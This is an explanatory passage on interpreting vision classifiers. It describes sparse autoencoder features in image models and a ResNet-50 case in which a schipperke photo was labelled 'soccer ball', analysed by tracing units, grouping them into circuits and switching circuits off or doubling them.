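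In vision models, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features that match objects and animal body parts, found without labels for them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to a classifier of aircraft types. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of a plane, and Sharma tested some of them by suppressing the feature or blurring the matching part of the image. Other features had several meanings. Sharma studied only the last stage of the network, so the results don't show how earlier layers build what it detects there.

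### From a path to an explanation

A schipperke is a small black dog. Kwon and colleagues studied a picture of one that ResNet-50 had labelled "soccer ball", and their analysis shows what each step towards an explanation adds:

| Step | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the path for "soccer ball" | Which units supported the wrong label | What those units detect |
| Group the active units into circuits and look at the images that activate them most | Some circuits respond to balls and others to black objects | Whether they affected the decision |
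| Switch off or double each circuit | How each one changes the score for "schipperke" | Whether the names given to the circuits are right |

Kwon and colleagues carried out the second and third steps in the network's last block. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the schipperke score more than switching off any other circuit they tested. When they doubled circuits instead, the score rose most for one that responded to black objects. These results suggest that the network detected evidence for both labels, but the evidence for a ball outweighed the evidence for a small black dog.

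This explanation makes predictions that a path alone does not. If there is a ball in the picture, painting it out should change the label to "schipperke". Showing the network black cats, black handbags and schipperkes with paler coats would also test the name "black objects". If the handbags activate the circuit as strongly as the dogs do, the circuit detects a colour, and the network may be recognising this breed partly by its black coat.
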